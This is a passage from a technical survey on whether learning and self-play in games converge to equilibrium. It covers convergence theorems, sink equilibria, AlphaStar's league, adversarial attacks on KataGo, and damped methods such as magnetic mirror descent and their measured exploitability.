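Milionis and colleagues summarize their theorem as showing that, in some games, any dynamics must have starting points that never end up at an equilibrium. That is too strong, as two of them acknowledge in a later paper with Oliver Biggar. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, separate several definitions of convergence, of which three matter most:

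| Requirement | Does some rule meet it in every game? |
|---|---|
| Play converges to some equilibrium from every start | Yes |
| In addition, a Lyapunov function falls everywhere except at equilibria | Yes |
| In addition, all equilibria are at rest and the function is constant on each connected set of them | No |

Picking one equilibrium and moving straight towards it meets the first two requirements. In the loop game, however, this rule moves away from every other equilibrium on the loop, so it fails the third.

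This rule is useless as a model of learning because using it requires knowing an equilibrium in advance. Biggar and colleagues make this objection precise by showing that a computer can quickly find an equilibrium if it is given a line that passes through one. The direction of a single step gives such a line, so any efficient method for computing the steps could also be used to find equilibria efficiently. Most computer scientists believe that no efficient method for finding equilibria exists for general games.

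They conjecture that the same is true of every rule that converges to equilibrium in all games. The known difficulty of finding equilibria doesn't settle the conjecture, because a rule whose steps are easy to compute might need exponentially many steps. They did prove the weaker result that if both the rule and its Lyapunov function are easy to compute, then PPAD and CLS, two classes of problems widely believed to differ, are the same.

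Exploitability, defined as the players' total possible gain, is easy to compute in a two-player game with a payoff table. So if those classes differ, no easily computed rule can keep lowering exploitability until it reaches equilibrium in every such game. This is a more serious problem for the equilibrium view than the loop, because exploitability was supposed to serve as the objective. The problem again doesn't arise in two-player zero-sum games, whose equilibria are easy to compute when the payoff table is small enough to write out.

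### Local equilibria in zero-sum games

When the players are neural networks, a player's payoff is usually not a concave function of its parameters, so a zero-sum game may have no full equilibrium. Researchers often look instead for first-order equilibria, where no player's payoff slopes upward in any direction the player is allowed to move. In *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026) found that these equilibria can form a loop even in a simple zero-sum game.

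Each player chooses three numbers between 0 and 1. Player 1 chooses x and receives

x₁x₂ − x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − x₂ + ½|x − y|²

and player 2 chooses y and pays that amount. Player 2 does best by copying x. Player 1's slope then comes only from the first four terms, and it is zero or pushes against a wall of the cube along six edges, from (0, 0, 0) through (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1) back to the start. The only other first-order equilibrium is at the centre of the cube.

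The soap-film argument also applies here. If a learning method is continuous, deterministic and at rest at every first-order equilibrium, the set of these equilibria cannot be a stable attractor for all starting points. This result covers projected gradient learning, including versions with momentum or changing step sizes. Adding bounded memory doesn't avoid it if the resting states, with the memory included, still form a loop. For approximate versions of this set, the result also holds in all sufficiently similar games.

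However, the points on this loop are poor candidates for an objective. If both players are at (0, 0, 0) and player 1 raises its first number to 0.1, it gains 0.005. A similar move improves a player's payoff at every other point of the loop and at the centre, so this game has no local Nash equilibrium. The theorem is a problem for anyone who takes the goal of such training to be the full set of points where gradients vanish, but it does not show that learners miss a state that either player would want to keep.

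### Rules that escape the theorems

Hart and Mas-Colell showed in 2006 that uncoupled players with finite memories can get close to equilibrium in every finite game by experimenting at random. In effect, they search until they find a state in which nobody wants to change. Equilibrium is an objective of this search only as a stopping condition, because the players need not improve any function along the way.

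**Memory.** A player can use its memory to forecast. In the xy game, suppose each player responds to where the other's number will be a short time γ from now if it keeps its present speed:

x′ = −(y + γy′)
y′ = x + γx′

Solving these equations for x′ and y′ shows that the squared distance from the equilibrium shrinks at the relative rate 2γ/(1 + γ²), whereas it stays constant without the forecast. In *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Toonsi and Shamma (2026) studied equilibria in which every move has a positive probability. They proved that if such an equilibrium is isolated and meets a regularity condition that holds in almost all games, some uncoupled rule with memory converges to it from nearby, and still does so after small changes to the payoffs. They also constructed pairs of games for which no single rule can learn both equilibria, so the designer who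 picks a rule to suit the game supplies some of the knowledge that the players lack.

The average of the moves in fictitious play converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but not in every game. In rock-paper-scissors, each run of the same move was three rounds longer than the one before, so a single run had less and less effect on the average. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) explain in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* that in Shapley's game, where fictitious play never converges, the runs grow by a constant factor instead. The latest cycle through the moves always makes up a large share of the total, so the average keeps moving.

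### The outcome of learning as the meaning of a game

Christos Papadimitriou and Georgios Piliouras took a more radical position in 2019, arguing that if learning doesn't lead to equilibrium, the concept of equilibrium is at fault, and game theorists should study whatever learning does lead to. They define the meaning of a game as a function that takes a distribution over starting strategies and returns a distribution over the attractors of the learning process. In the driving game, if the initial share of drivers on the left is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, the function assigns equal probability to everyone driving on the left and everyone driving on the right, and zero probability to the third equilibrium, an even split.

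To find the attractors without simulating the process, they suggested looking at the preference graph. Each combination of moves is a node, and an arrow leads from one node to another if a single player can make that change and gain by it. A sink equilibrium is a set of nodes that are all reachable from one another and that no arrow leaves. Here is a version of Shapley's game:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
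|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | −1, −1 |
| **Centre** | −1, −1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 1 | −1, −1 | 1, 0 |

From Top-Left, the only profitable change is for the column player to switch to Middle. The row player then switches to Centre, the column player to Right, and so on through the six cells without a −1 until they are back at Top-Left. No profitable switch leads out of this cycle, so it is a sink equilibrium. The players' payoffs add up to 1 in every cell of the cycle, while at the Nash equilibrium, where both choose each move a third of the time, they average 0 each. The players therefore have no obvious reason to aim for the Nash equilibrium.

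Biggar and Papadimitriou proved in their 2026 paper that a sink equilibrium consisting of a single cycle is always an attractor of the replicator dynamic. They also gave an efficient test for whether a cycle is stable, and showed that a cycle is stable under the replicator dynamic exactly when it is stable under continuous best-response learning. This equivalence supports the view that the goal is where the process settles, because where it settles then depends less on the choice of learning rule.

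Every attractor of the replicator dynamic contains at least one sink equilibrium, and researchers had conjectured that the two match one to one. Biggar and Papadimitriou refuted this in the 2025 paper with games in which a single attractor contains two sink equilibria. Researchers do not yet know whether an efficient algorithm can describe the attractors of every game.

Sink equilibria are also uninformative in the games where Nash equilibrium works best. In rock-paper-scissors, a losing player can always switch to a move that draws or wins, and a drawing player can switch to one that wins. These switches connect all nine combinations of moves, so the only sink equilibrium is the entire game. That matches the recurrent play of two replicator learners, but it gives an engineer no way to rank policies, whereas exploitability ranks the even mixture first.

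## Whether self-play in large systems goes in circles

The theorems in the last section concern small games and simplified learning rules. In Go, chess, Dota 2 and StarCraft II, neural networks trained largely by self-play reached professional level or better, so their training can't have only gone in circles. A program can still get stronger on average while forgetting how to beat some of its earlier versions, and developers have built in different amounts of protection against this.

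### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned Go from the rules alone. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a loop with three parts:

1. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself, using a tree search with 1,600 simulations to choose each move.
2. Training adjusts a network to predict the search's choices and the winners, using the latest 500,000 games.
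3. After every 1,000 training steps, the adjusted network plays 400 games against the best one and replaces it if it wins more than 55% of them.

An equally strong network would pass the threshold by chance only about 2% of the time, but the threshold doesn't prevent cycles, because each new network plays only the current best. A program that moved from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock would pass at every step.

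Other evidence suggests that AlphaGo Zero didn't cycle. Its Elo rating rose smoothly over three days, and Silver and colleagues report none of the oscillation or forgetting that earlier research had led them to expect. It then won 100–0 against the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. This result is more informative than the 55% test because AlphaGo Zero had never trained against that opponent.

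AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, dropped the test. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a single network that is updated continually and always generates games with its latest parameters. AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and won 60 of 100 Go games against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero and AlphaGo Zero differed in other ways too, so this wasn't a controlled comparison, but the results show that self-play in these games can make progress without the test.

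### OpenAI Five's past opponents

OpenAI Five, a program that plays the five-on-five video game Dota 2, beat the world champions in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the program played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past versions. OpenAI included past versions to prevent "strategy collapse", in which a program learns just enough to beat its immediate predecessor and forgets how to handle other opponents. Each past version had a quality score that fell when the current version beat it, so the program more often faced the versions it still had trouble beating.

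Berner and colleagues say they chose many details of the system without full ablations, which are experiments that remove one component at a time. The program's success therefore doesn't show that it needed the 20%.

They opened the program to the public for four days to test whether unusual play could beat it consistently. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, or 99.0% without the 3,140 games that its opponents abandoned. Twenty-nine teams won the other 42 games, some of them more than once. The public plays in more varied ways than a pool of the program's past versions, but few people can search for a weakness as persistently as a program trained to find one.

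### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a war game with three playable races and many strategies that counter one another. For AlphaStar, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, replaced the pool of past versions with a league of 12 learning agents, which regularly added frozen copies of themselves as new players. After 44 days the league had almost 900 players. The agents had three different jobs:

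- **Three main agents**, one per race, had to beat everyone. They played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against all past players. The other 15% were against past main exploiters and older main agents that they could no longer beat.
- **Three main exploiters** looked for weaknesses in the current main agents. When they rarely won, they practised against earlier versions.
- **Six league exploiters** played against all past players, looking for strategies that nobody in the league could beat.

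After adding a copy of itself to the league, a main exploiter restarted from a network that imitated human players, and a league exploiter did so a quarter of the time. An exploiter's strategy had to expose a weakness, but it didn't have to be sound.

Equal weights, as in fictitious play, waste games on opponents that the agent always beats. The league instead weighted each opponent by a function of x, the agent's chance of beating it. The usual weight was (1 − x)^p, where a larger p concentrates play on the hardest opponents. The alternative, x(1 − x), favours opponents of similar strength. With three opponents and p = 2, the shares of games are:

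| Chance of beating the opponent | Equal weights | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 33% | 24% | 74% |
| 10% | 33% | 76% | 26% |

Vinyals and colleagues compared ways of choosing opponents in shorter runs with one race and one map. They measured forgetting by the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training:

| Opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
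|---|---|---|
| Past versions, equally weighted | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, hard ones favoured | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current version, half past versions with hard ones favoured | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play produced nearly the highest rating and by far the most forgetting. The two best methods differ by only 21 Elo points, or about a 53% win rate, so the ratings alone would have given almost no reason to keep past opponents. Playing only past versions prevented forgetting but made learning much slower.

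In the full run, Vinyals and colleagues also computed the Nash equilibrium of the game in which each side picks one of the league's saved players. If training had gone in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors, old players would have kept a large share of the weight in this equilibrium. Instead, most of the weight was on recent players. For example, one player entered the equilibrium on day 20 and dropped out five days later, when newer players dominated it. This is good evidence that the league as a whole kept improving, at least when measured against the strategies it had found.

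### Why cycles might shrink as players improve

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation for why simple self-play is enough in some games. It proposes that games people enjoy have a common shape, where height represents skill and width represents the amount of cycling among strategies of similar skill. The shape is narrow at the bottom, widest at middling skill and narrow again at the top, because there are many more ways to be mediocre than to be excellent.

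To measure the width, they start from a table of results between many strategies and sort it by Nash clustering:

1. Find the equilibrium of the table.
2. Put every strategy that the equilibrium uses into the first cluster and remove those strategies.
3. Repeat with the remaining strategies until none are left.

Suppose a champion beats everyone, a beginner loses to everyone, and three intermediate players beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. The first cluster contains the champion, the second the three intermediate players, and the third the beginner. The cluster sizes of 1, 3 and 1 form a very small spinning top. Czarnecki and colleagues also count the three-player cycles that pass through each strategy, which here is one for each intermediate player and zero for the champion and the beginner.

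They applied these measures to eight small board games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. For each game they generated about 1,000 players from standard search programs with different depths and random seeds, including some that tried to lose. In all eight games, the clusters were largest at medium skill. In Blotto, a game of dividing troops between battlefields, the clusters instead kept growing with skill.

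In a further experiment, a learner kept a fixed-size population of strategies and repeatedly replaced the oldest with the weakest strategy that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled in nearly every game. Above a critical size, training on the board games almost always reached the strongest strategies, but in the disc game no population was large enough. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that tree search or imitation of humans starts a program at a high level of skill, where a small population or even plain self-play may be enough. This would explain why AlphaZero managed without a league and AlphaStar used one.

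The study has two limitations that matter here. For its ninth game, StarCraft II, the players came from AlphaStar's league, where each had trained to beat earlier ones. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that the result may reflect AlphaStar's training more than StarCraft. In the board games, none of the sampled players had trained to exploit a particular strong opponent, so the sample could easily miss a weak strategy that beats a champion.

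### Weak players that beat superhuman Go programs

Researchers soon found such strategies in full-size Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. They froze KataGo and trained an adversary solely to beat it. The adversary's tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

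Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, ending the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. After the researchers blocked this trick, a second adversary learned to let KataGo build a large ring of stones and then to capture the whole ring. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo with enough search to be superhuman, and 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

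Both adversaries beat KataGo but lose to amateurs, who in turn lose to KataGo. Wang and colleagues contrast this cycle with the claim that play becomes more transitive as skill rises. If the amateur always beats the adversary and always loses to KataGo, the equilibrium among the three gives each about a third of the weight. Nash clustering would then put a superhuman program and an amateur in the same cluster. Adding one kind of player can therefore greatly change the measured shape of the game at high skill levels.

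The cycle is a property of the game and doesn't show that KataGo's training went in circles. Self-play never reached the adversary's strategy, and KataGo may have improved steadily against all of its own past versions. The cycle also doesn't mean that strong Go play must be cyclic. Go has no hidden information or simultaneous moves, so at least one deterministic strategy can't be exploited, but KataGo hasn't found one.

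KataGo's developer and others tried to fix the weakness. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, and newly trained adversaries beat all three.

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions with the ring attack, so that KataGo could practise against it. KataGo learned to defend against the original adversary, but a retrained one beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo searched 65,536 steps per move. Another adversary used a trick unrelated to the ring attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. It beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 steps per move.

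**Repeated attack and defence.** Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary against KataGo and training KataGo against that adversary, for nine rounds. With at least 16 search steps per move, KataGo typically beat every adversary from earlier rounds. The adversaries also beat earlier versions of KataGo, so both sides seemed to be progressing without cycling. But a new adversary that had never met the intermediate versions won 81% of games against the final KataGo at 512 steps, after training with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program. The defence had some effect, since the same adversary won only 4% of games at 4,096 steps.

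KataGo's network builds its evaluation of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it misjudges large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. This program still lost 78% of games to a retrained adversary. The researchers consider self-play a likely remaining cause, because an equally strong opponent that reasons the same way gives a program little incentive to explore unusual positions.

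They also found that defending against any fixed attack takes much less computation than finding a new one. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defences. They suggest that attacks that take far less computation to train, or methods derived from double oracle, might eventually cover enough strategies to make a Go program robust.

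### Which measurements reveal a cycle

A self-play run cycles if later versions lose to earlier ones that the run had already surpassed. A run that never cycles can still end with an exploitable program. These two failures are easy to confuse, and most measurements of progress can detect at most one of them.

Elo ratings can hide cycles. Suppose each version plays only its predecessor and wins 75% of the time. Its rating rises by about 190 points at each step, or 1,900 points in ten steps, even if the latest version would lose to the first. If the versions in a cycle all play one another equally often, their ratings are equal, as in the disc game, and the cycle looks like a plateau. Silver and colleagues anchored the final ratings of the AlphaGo programs to matches against human players, because self-play alone would have made those ratings unrealistically high.

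The most direct test for a cycle is a table of results between all saved versions, which Zhang and colleagues call an evaluation matrix. In a steadily improving run, each version beats all earlier ones. In a cyclic run, wins and losses against earlier versions alternate. The other tests in this section compare as follows:

| Measurement | Can it detect a cycle in training? | Can it detect exploitability? |
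|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the previous best version | No, every step of a cycle passes | No |
| Elo rating | Not reliably | No |
| Table of results between saved versions | Yes, if the saved versions span the cycle | Only by opponents in the table |
| Lowest win rate against past versions | Yes, though a general decline looks the same | Only by past versions |
| Equilibrium over saved versions | Yes, old versions keep their weight | Only by opponents in the pool |
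| Matches against outside players | Only if they exploit what the program forgot | Sometimes |
| New adversary trained against a frozen copy | No | Yes, but a failed attack proves little |

A low minimum win rate is also hard to interpret, because a version saved very recently should win about half its games even if training is going well, and the minimum of many noisy estimates tends to be too low. In the AlphaStar experiments, the 46% for plain self-play is informative mainly because the other methods, measured the same way, scored about 70%.

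### What a league optimizes

On one reading, AlphaStar's league approximates the equilibrium, which the rules of StarCraft fix. The weighting of opponents supports this. If x_i is the main agent's chance of beating frozen opponent i, the average update from these games is proportional to

Σ (1 − x_i)^p ∇x_i

By the chain rule, this sum is the gradient of

−(1/(p + 1)) Σ (1 − x_i)^(p + 1)

so while the pool stays the same, sufficiently small updates improve a fixed function. This is a deduction from the weighting formula, and it ignores draws and assumes that the league's estimates of x_i are up to date. With p = 0 the function measures the average chance of losing. As p grows, the most dangerous opponent counts for more and more, and Vinyals and colleagues describe the method as a smooth approximation to optimizing the worst case.

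The choice of p affects which policy is better. Suppose one policy wins 90% of its games against one past opponent and 50% against another, while a second policy wins 68% against both. The first policy has the higher average. But with p = 1, the squared chances of losing add up to 0.26 for the first policy and about 0.20 for the second, so the second is better.

The league's function covers only the opponents in its pool, not every possible opponent as exploitability does. The exploiters were meant to narrow this gap. Adding main exploiters to a league of main agents raised the main agents' Elo rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The same additions raised the leagues' relative population performance from 6% to 35% and then to 62%.

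On the other reading, the designers supplied an objective that self-play lacked. They chose p, the exploiters' targets and the shares of games, and the function changed whenever a new player joined the pool. In its account of the league, DeepMind (2019) calls it a key insight that "playing to win is insufficient". The designers also rewarded agents for following human strategies and penalized them for departing from human-like play. That penalty doesn't follow from the rules of StarCraft, and a policy that minimizes it isn't necessarily closer to equilibrium. In the shorter runs, agents with all of this human data reached a rating of 1,540, while those with none reached 149.

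The two readings are compatible if the designers wanted training to reach the equilibrium and chose the league's changing function as the means. Whether this worked depends on how well the exploiters searched for weaknesses. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes a smaller league of the same type, with one main agent and four exploiters, in which the main agent kept improving but the league's strategies remained limited in variety and strength. In 2023, Huang, Wu and colleagues at Tencent gave exploiters specific goals and found them much better than AlphaStar's type at spotting weaknesses. In AlphaStar's run, the main exploiters did worse over time, which Vinyals and colleagues take as a sign that the main agents became more robust. But if better exploiters would have found more weaknesses, part of that decline may reflect the limits of the search.

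## Whether damped self-play approaches equilibrium

AlphaStar's league kept its agents from forgetting by choosing their opponents. Several newer programs play only against their latest version, and their designers damp the learning instead. In theory, damping can make self-play converge where it would otherwise circle, so these programs bear directly on whether self-play approaches an equilibrium.

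### Magnetic mirror descent

The best-known damping method, magnetic mirror descent (MMD), comes from Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*. At each update, the player moves to the policy π that maximizes

(average of q(a) under π) − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, π_old)

where the KL divergence measures how far apart two policies are. The three terms do different jobs:

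- **Value.** q(a) is the expected payoff of action a against the current opponent. On its own, this term would make the player switch to a best response.
- **Pull.** ρ is a fixed reference policy, the "magnet", which is often uniform play. The larger α is, the more it costs to stray from ρ.
- **Step limit.** π_old is the current policy. A small η makes large changes expensive.

The solution has a simple form:

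π_new(a) ∝ [π_old(a) · ρ(a)^(αη) · e^(η q(a))]^(1/(1 + αη))

With α = 0, this is multiplicative weights, which drifts outwards in rock-paper-scissors. When the earlier policy (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) plays a copy of itself with η = 0.2, one step without the pull lowers the product of the three probabilities by 0.19%, moving the policy further from the even mixture. With α = 0.2 and a uniform reference policy, the step raises the product by 1.1%. The pull has the same effect as the damping that turned the circle in the xy game into an inward spiral.

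Sokota and colleagues (2022) proved that the spiral converges to its centre in two-player zero-sum games. If both players use the update and η is at most α/L², where L is the largest absolute payoff in the table, each step divides the divergence between the end point and the current policies by at least 1 + ηα. In games with many decisions, programs usually apply the update separately at each decision. The theorem doesn't cover that version, although policies updated this way also converged in experiments on small games.

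### What the process converges to

The end point is an equilibrium of a different game, in which each player's payoff includes the pull. With a uniform reference policy, each player chooses action a with probability proportional to e^(q(a)/α), so better actions are more likely but every action keeps a nonzero probability. Game theorists call this a quantal response equilibrium.

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, it coincides with the Nash equilibrium, because both are the even mixture. If every win or loss that involves paper counts double, the two separate. The Nash equilibrium is then to play rock 40%, paper 20% and scissors 40% of the time, and the regularized equilibria are:

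| Strength of the pull, α | Rock, paper, scissors | Exploitability in the original game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.306, 0.267, 0.427 | 0.228 |
| 0.5 | 0.334, 0.227, 0.439 | 0.120 |
| 0.2 | 0.371, 0.205, 0.424 | 0.040 |
| 0.1 | 0.386, 0.201, 0.413 | 0.017 |
| 0.05 | 0.393, 0.200, 0.407 | 0.008 |
| Limit as α approaches 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0 |

A weaker pull gives a better end point but slower convergence. The largest payoff here is 2, so the theorem allows steps of at most α/4. At the guaranteed rate, halving the divergence takes about 3 steps when α = 1 and about 280 when α = 0.1. It therefore makes sense to start with a strong pull and large steps, then reduce both.

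Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, point out that with a fixed pull, exploitability stays above zero however long training lasts. They know of no convergence results for MMD when the pull weakens during training. Regularized Nash dynamics (R-NaD) instead keeps the pull strong and periodically replaces the reference policy with the current one. In the example with α = 0.5, the first solution has an exploitability of 0.120, and solving again with that solution as the reference policy lowers it to 0.062. Repeating this leads to a Nash equilibrium.

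### Exact exploitability in five games

General-purpose policy gradient methods already contain rough versions of MMD's three terms. PPO raises expected return, usually adds a bonus for randomness that pulls the policy towards uniform play, and clips its probability ratios to limit each step. Rudolph and colleagues therefore suspected that PPO had done badly in earlier comparisons only because researchers had tuned it poorly.

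The study compared seven algorithms on five games: Liar's Dice, and four versions of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. Each game has between 6 and 27 million situations in which a player may have to act, few enough for a program to compute an exact best response in under two minutes. Each algorithm had 50 settings, or 350 in all, and each setting got three runs per game. Each algorithm's five best settings then got ten new runs per game, for a total of 7,000 runs.

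The methods built on fictitious play, double oracle and regret minimization did not beat the three generic policy gradient methods, MMD, PPO and phasic policy gradient. (Regret minimization adjusts each decision according to how much better the alternatives would have done.) Neural fictitious self-play and R-NaD came close in some games. R-NaD performed worse even though, unlike MMD, it has a proof of convergence to Nash equilibrium, but that proof doesn't determine how close a neural network gets to equilibrium in 10 million steps.

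The policy gradient methods did best with randomness bonuses of 0.05 to 0.2, while the defaults in seven popular code libraries are between 0 and 0.01. Earlier researchers may have tested PPO with too little damping and blamed self-play for the poor results.

Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge that four of the five games are similar, that they tested only one of the many algorithms in each rival family, and that preliminary runs suggested every algorithm would have kept improving with more training.

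### Noise and the strength of the pull

In *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Fan and Farina (2026) identified another obstacle to low exploitability. PPO's usual estimate of an action's value includes the luck of the random actions that followed it. In most one-player problems this noise fades as the policy becomes less random, but at a mixed equilibrium it persists. In matching pennies, heads and tails are equally good at equilibrium, yet every game makes the chosen side look 1 better or worse than it is. Their method, variance-reduced policy optimization (VRPO), learns a value for every action and averages over the actions that might have followed.

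The table shows their results alongside some from Rudolph and colleagues. An exploitability of 1 means that a worst-case opponent wins every game. Hex has no draws, so an exploitability of 0.115 there means that the opponent wins about 56% of games.

| Method | Abrupt Dark Hex | Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-space response oracles, median setting | 1.00 | 0.99 | Rudolph and colleagues |
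| The same, 10th percentile of settings | 0.75 | 0.80 | Rudolph and colleagues |
| MMD, best of four pulls | 0.115 | 0.113 | Fan and Farina |
| VRPO, best of four pulls | 0.086 | 0.089 | Fan and Farina |
| Regret minimization without a neural network | 0.001 | 0.0004 | Rudolph and colleagues |

The training budgets differ, so only the large gaps mean much. The last row, from a solver that stores every decision separately, shows how far the neural networks still are from equilibrium in games small enough to check.

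Fan and Farina report that VRPO lowered exploitability by more than 15% compared with tuned baselines. The margin shrinks to between 3% and 14% if each baseline uses its own best pull from their tests. Those tests are more informative about damping than the comparison between methods. The pull started at the strength shown and halved by the end of training:

| Starting pull | MMD, Dark Hex | VRPO, Dark Hex | MMD, Liar's Dice | VRPO, Liar's Dice |
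|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.185 | 0.232 | 0.211 | 0.330 |
| 0.05 | 0.115 | 0.102 | 0.103 | 0.127 |
| 0.1 | 0.146 | 0.086 | 0.114 | 0.099 |
| 0.2 | 0.219 | 0.107 | 0.179 | 0.129 |

Exploitability is lowest at a moderate pull in every column. It rises when the pull is stronger, which fits the theory, because the regularized equilibrium moves away from the Nash equilibrium. The rise at weaker pulls could come from rotation that the pull is too weak to control, noise, or policies that lost their randomness too early.

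### Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and there are more than 10³³ possible arrangements. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, trained a program called Ataraxos for it by self-play with a schedule of damping. One network arranges the pieces and another moves them. For the moving network, the pull in training round n is 0.05/n^0.3, and the learning rate is 0.5/n^1.1, kept between 0.0001 and 0.000005. Over the roughly 42,000 rounds of training, this gives:

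| Training round | Pull | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.0063 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0.0032 | 0.00002 |
| 42,000 | 0.0021 | 0.000005 |

When the researchers reduced the pull too quickly, the program improved fast at first, then lost its randomness and with it most of its capacity to learn. It was also often easy to exploit. The program stayed weak when they reduced the pull too slowly.

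During a game, Ataraxos guesses the hidden pieces, plays out possible continuations and makes one more damped update before each move. Without the limit on step size, the search overfitted to the quirks of the program's own network, and its Elo rating fell from 2,218 to 1,733, below the 2,095 that the network achieved with no search.

Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, and won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Sokota and colleagues (2025) also compared 22 saved versions of Ataraxos in pairs, with at least 2,000 games per pair, and later versions generally beat earlier ones. This comparison is the most direct test for cycling described in the last section, and its result counts against the idea that damped self-play only cycles, though it covers only opponents from the same run.

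### Generals.io

In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) investigated whether training a program for a large strategy game requires a pool of opponents. In Generals.io, two players expand across a partly hidden map and try to capture each other's base. The program trained only against its current version, using PPO with a randomness bonus, and received a reward only for winning or losing. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings of a two-month trial on the public server and won 82.5% of 1,147 rated games. It beat the two strongest humans by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

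The deployed program used a running average of the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand rounds. From round 4,000 on, this averaged version was stronger than the latest version in every comparison, by a mean of 65 Elo points, and it was still 32 points ahead at round 39,000. Straka and colleagues suggest that the averaged version retains skills against opponents that the latest version no longer meets, which would mean that some rotation remained. But averaging also smooths out noise from individual updates, and they do not establish which effect caused the advantage.

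Their result shows that strong play in a large game doesn't require a league, but neither the Generals.io games nor the Stratego games measure exploitability. Niemeijer's series is a better test than single games against strangers, because he knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him and could look for a weakness and keep using it. But this is still a much weaker way to search for weaknesses than training an adversary, as researchers did against KataGo.

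### Whether damping reveals an objective or adds one

Damping with a fixed pull adds an objective. Sokota and colleagues (2022) proved that, apart from the step size, their update is equivalent to applying the same method without a pull to the regularized game. The designers' choices of α and ρ affect how the program plays. In poker, the pull made Fan and Farina's program try opening bets of its entire stack, which are far from equilibrium play. They removed such moves by making the finished policy less random than the one they had trained.

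If the pull toward the reference policy fades to zero, most of the designers' influence on the result disappears. The end points in the rock-paper-scissors table approach the Nash equilibrium, and a different reference policy would change the path but not the limit. In a game with several equilibria, however, the reference policy determines which one training approaches. For example, if rock-paper-scissors had two identical rock moves, any division of rock's one-third probability between them would be an equilibrium. A uniform reference policy would select the even split, though nothing in the game favors it.

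Damping also provides a measure of progress that plain self-play lacks. While the pull stays fixed and the steps are small enough, the divergence from the regularized equilibrium falls at every step, so it is a Lyapunov function. But computing it requires already knowing the equilibrium, and the function changes whenever the pull does.

An experiment in the smaller games could separate the two interpretations. Researchers would fix the pull at each of several strengths, train until exploitability stopped falling, and repeat the series with a different reference policy. If the game supplies the target, the remaining exploitability should shrink towards zero as the pull weakens, whichever reference policy they use. In the example above, it should shrink roughly in proportion to the pull. If it levels off above zero or rises, even with smaller steps and longer runs, training is not approaching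 the equilibrium. The tests by Fan and Farina can't settle this because runs with a weak pull used the same learning rates as the others and were no longer, whereas the theorem requires smaller steps and more of them.

Nobody can compute a best response in Stratego, so the nearest substitute would be to freeze versions of Ataraxos from several points in its schedule and train new adversaries against each with the same budget. If the adversaries won steadily less against later versions, that would support the equilibrium interpretation, although those versions might just be harder to learn against.

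## Whether an adversary must play its best response

In adversarial training, the adversary's only aim is to make the learner fail. If the adversary always plays its best response, the learner has a fixed objective, the worst-case loss. If the adversary follows a weaker fixed rule, the objective is still fixed, but it is a different function. If the adversary also learns, the loss depends on its parameters too, so there may be no fixed function of the learner's parameters to minimize.

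### The worst-case loss

Let L(θ, δ) be the learner's loss when its parameters are θ and the adversary chooses δ from a permitted set S. The worst-case loss is

M(θ) = max L(θ, δ) over all δ in S

Like exploitability, M depends only on the learner and the rules, so it can rank any two versions of a program.

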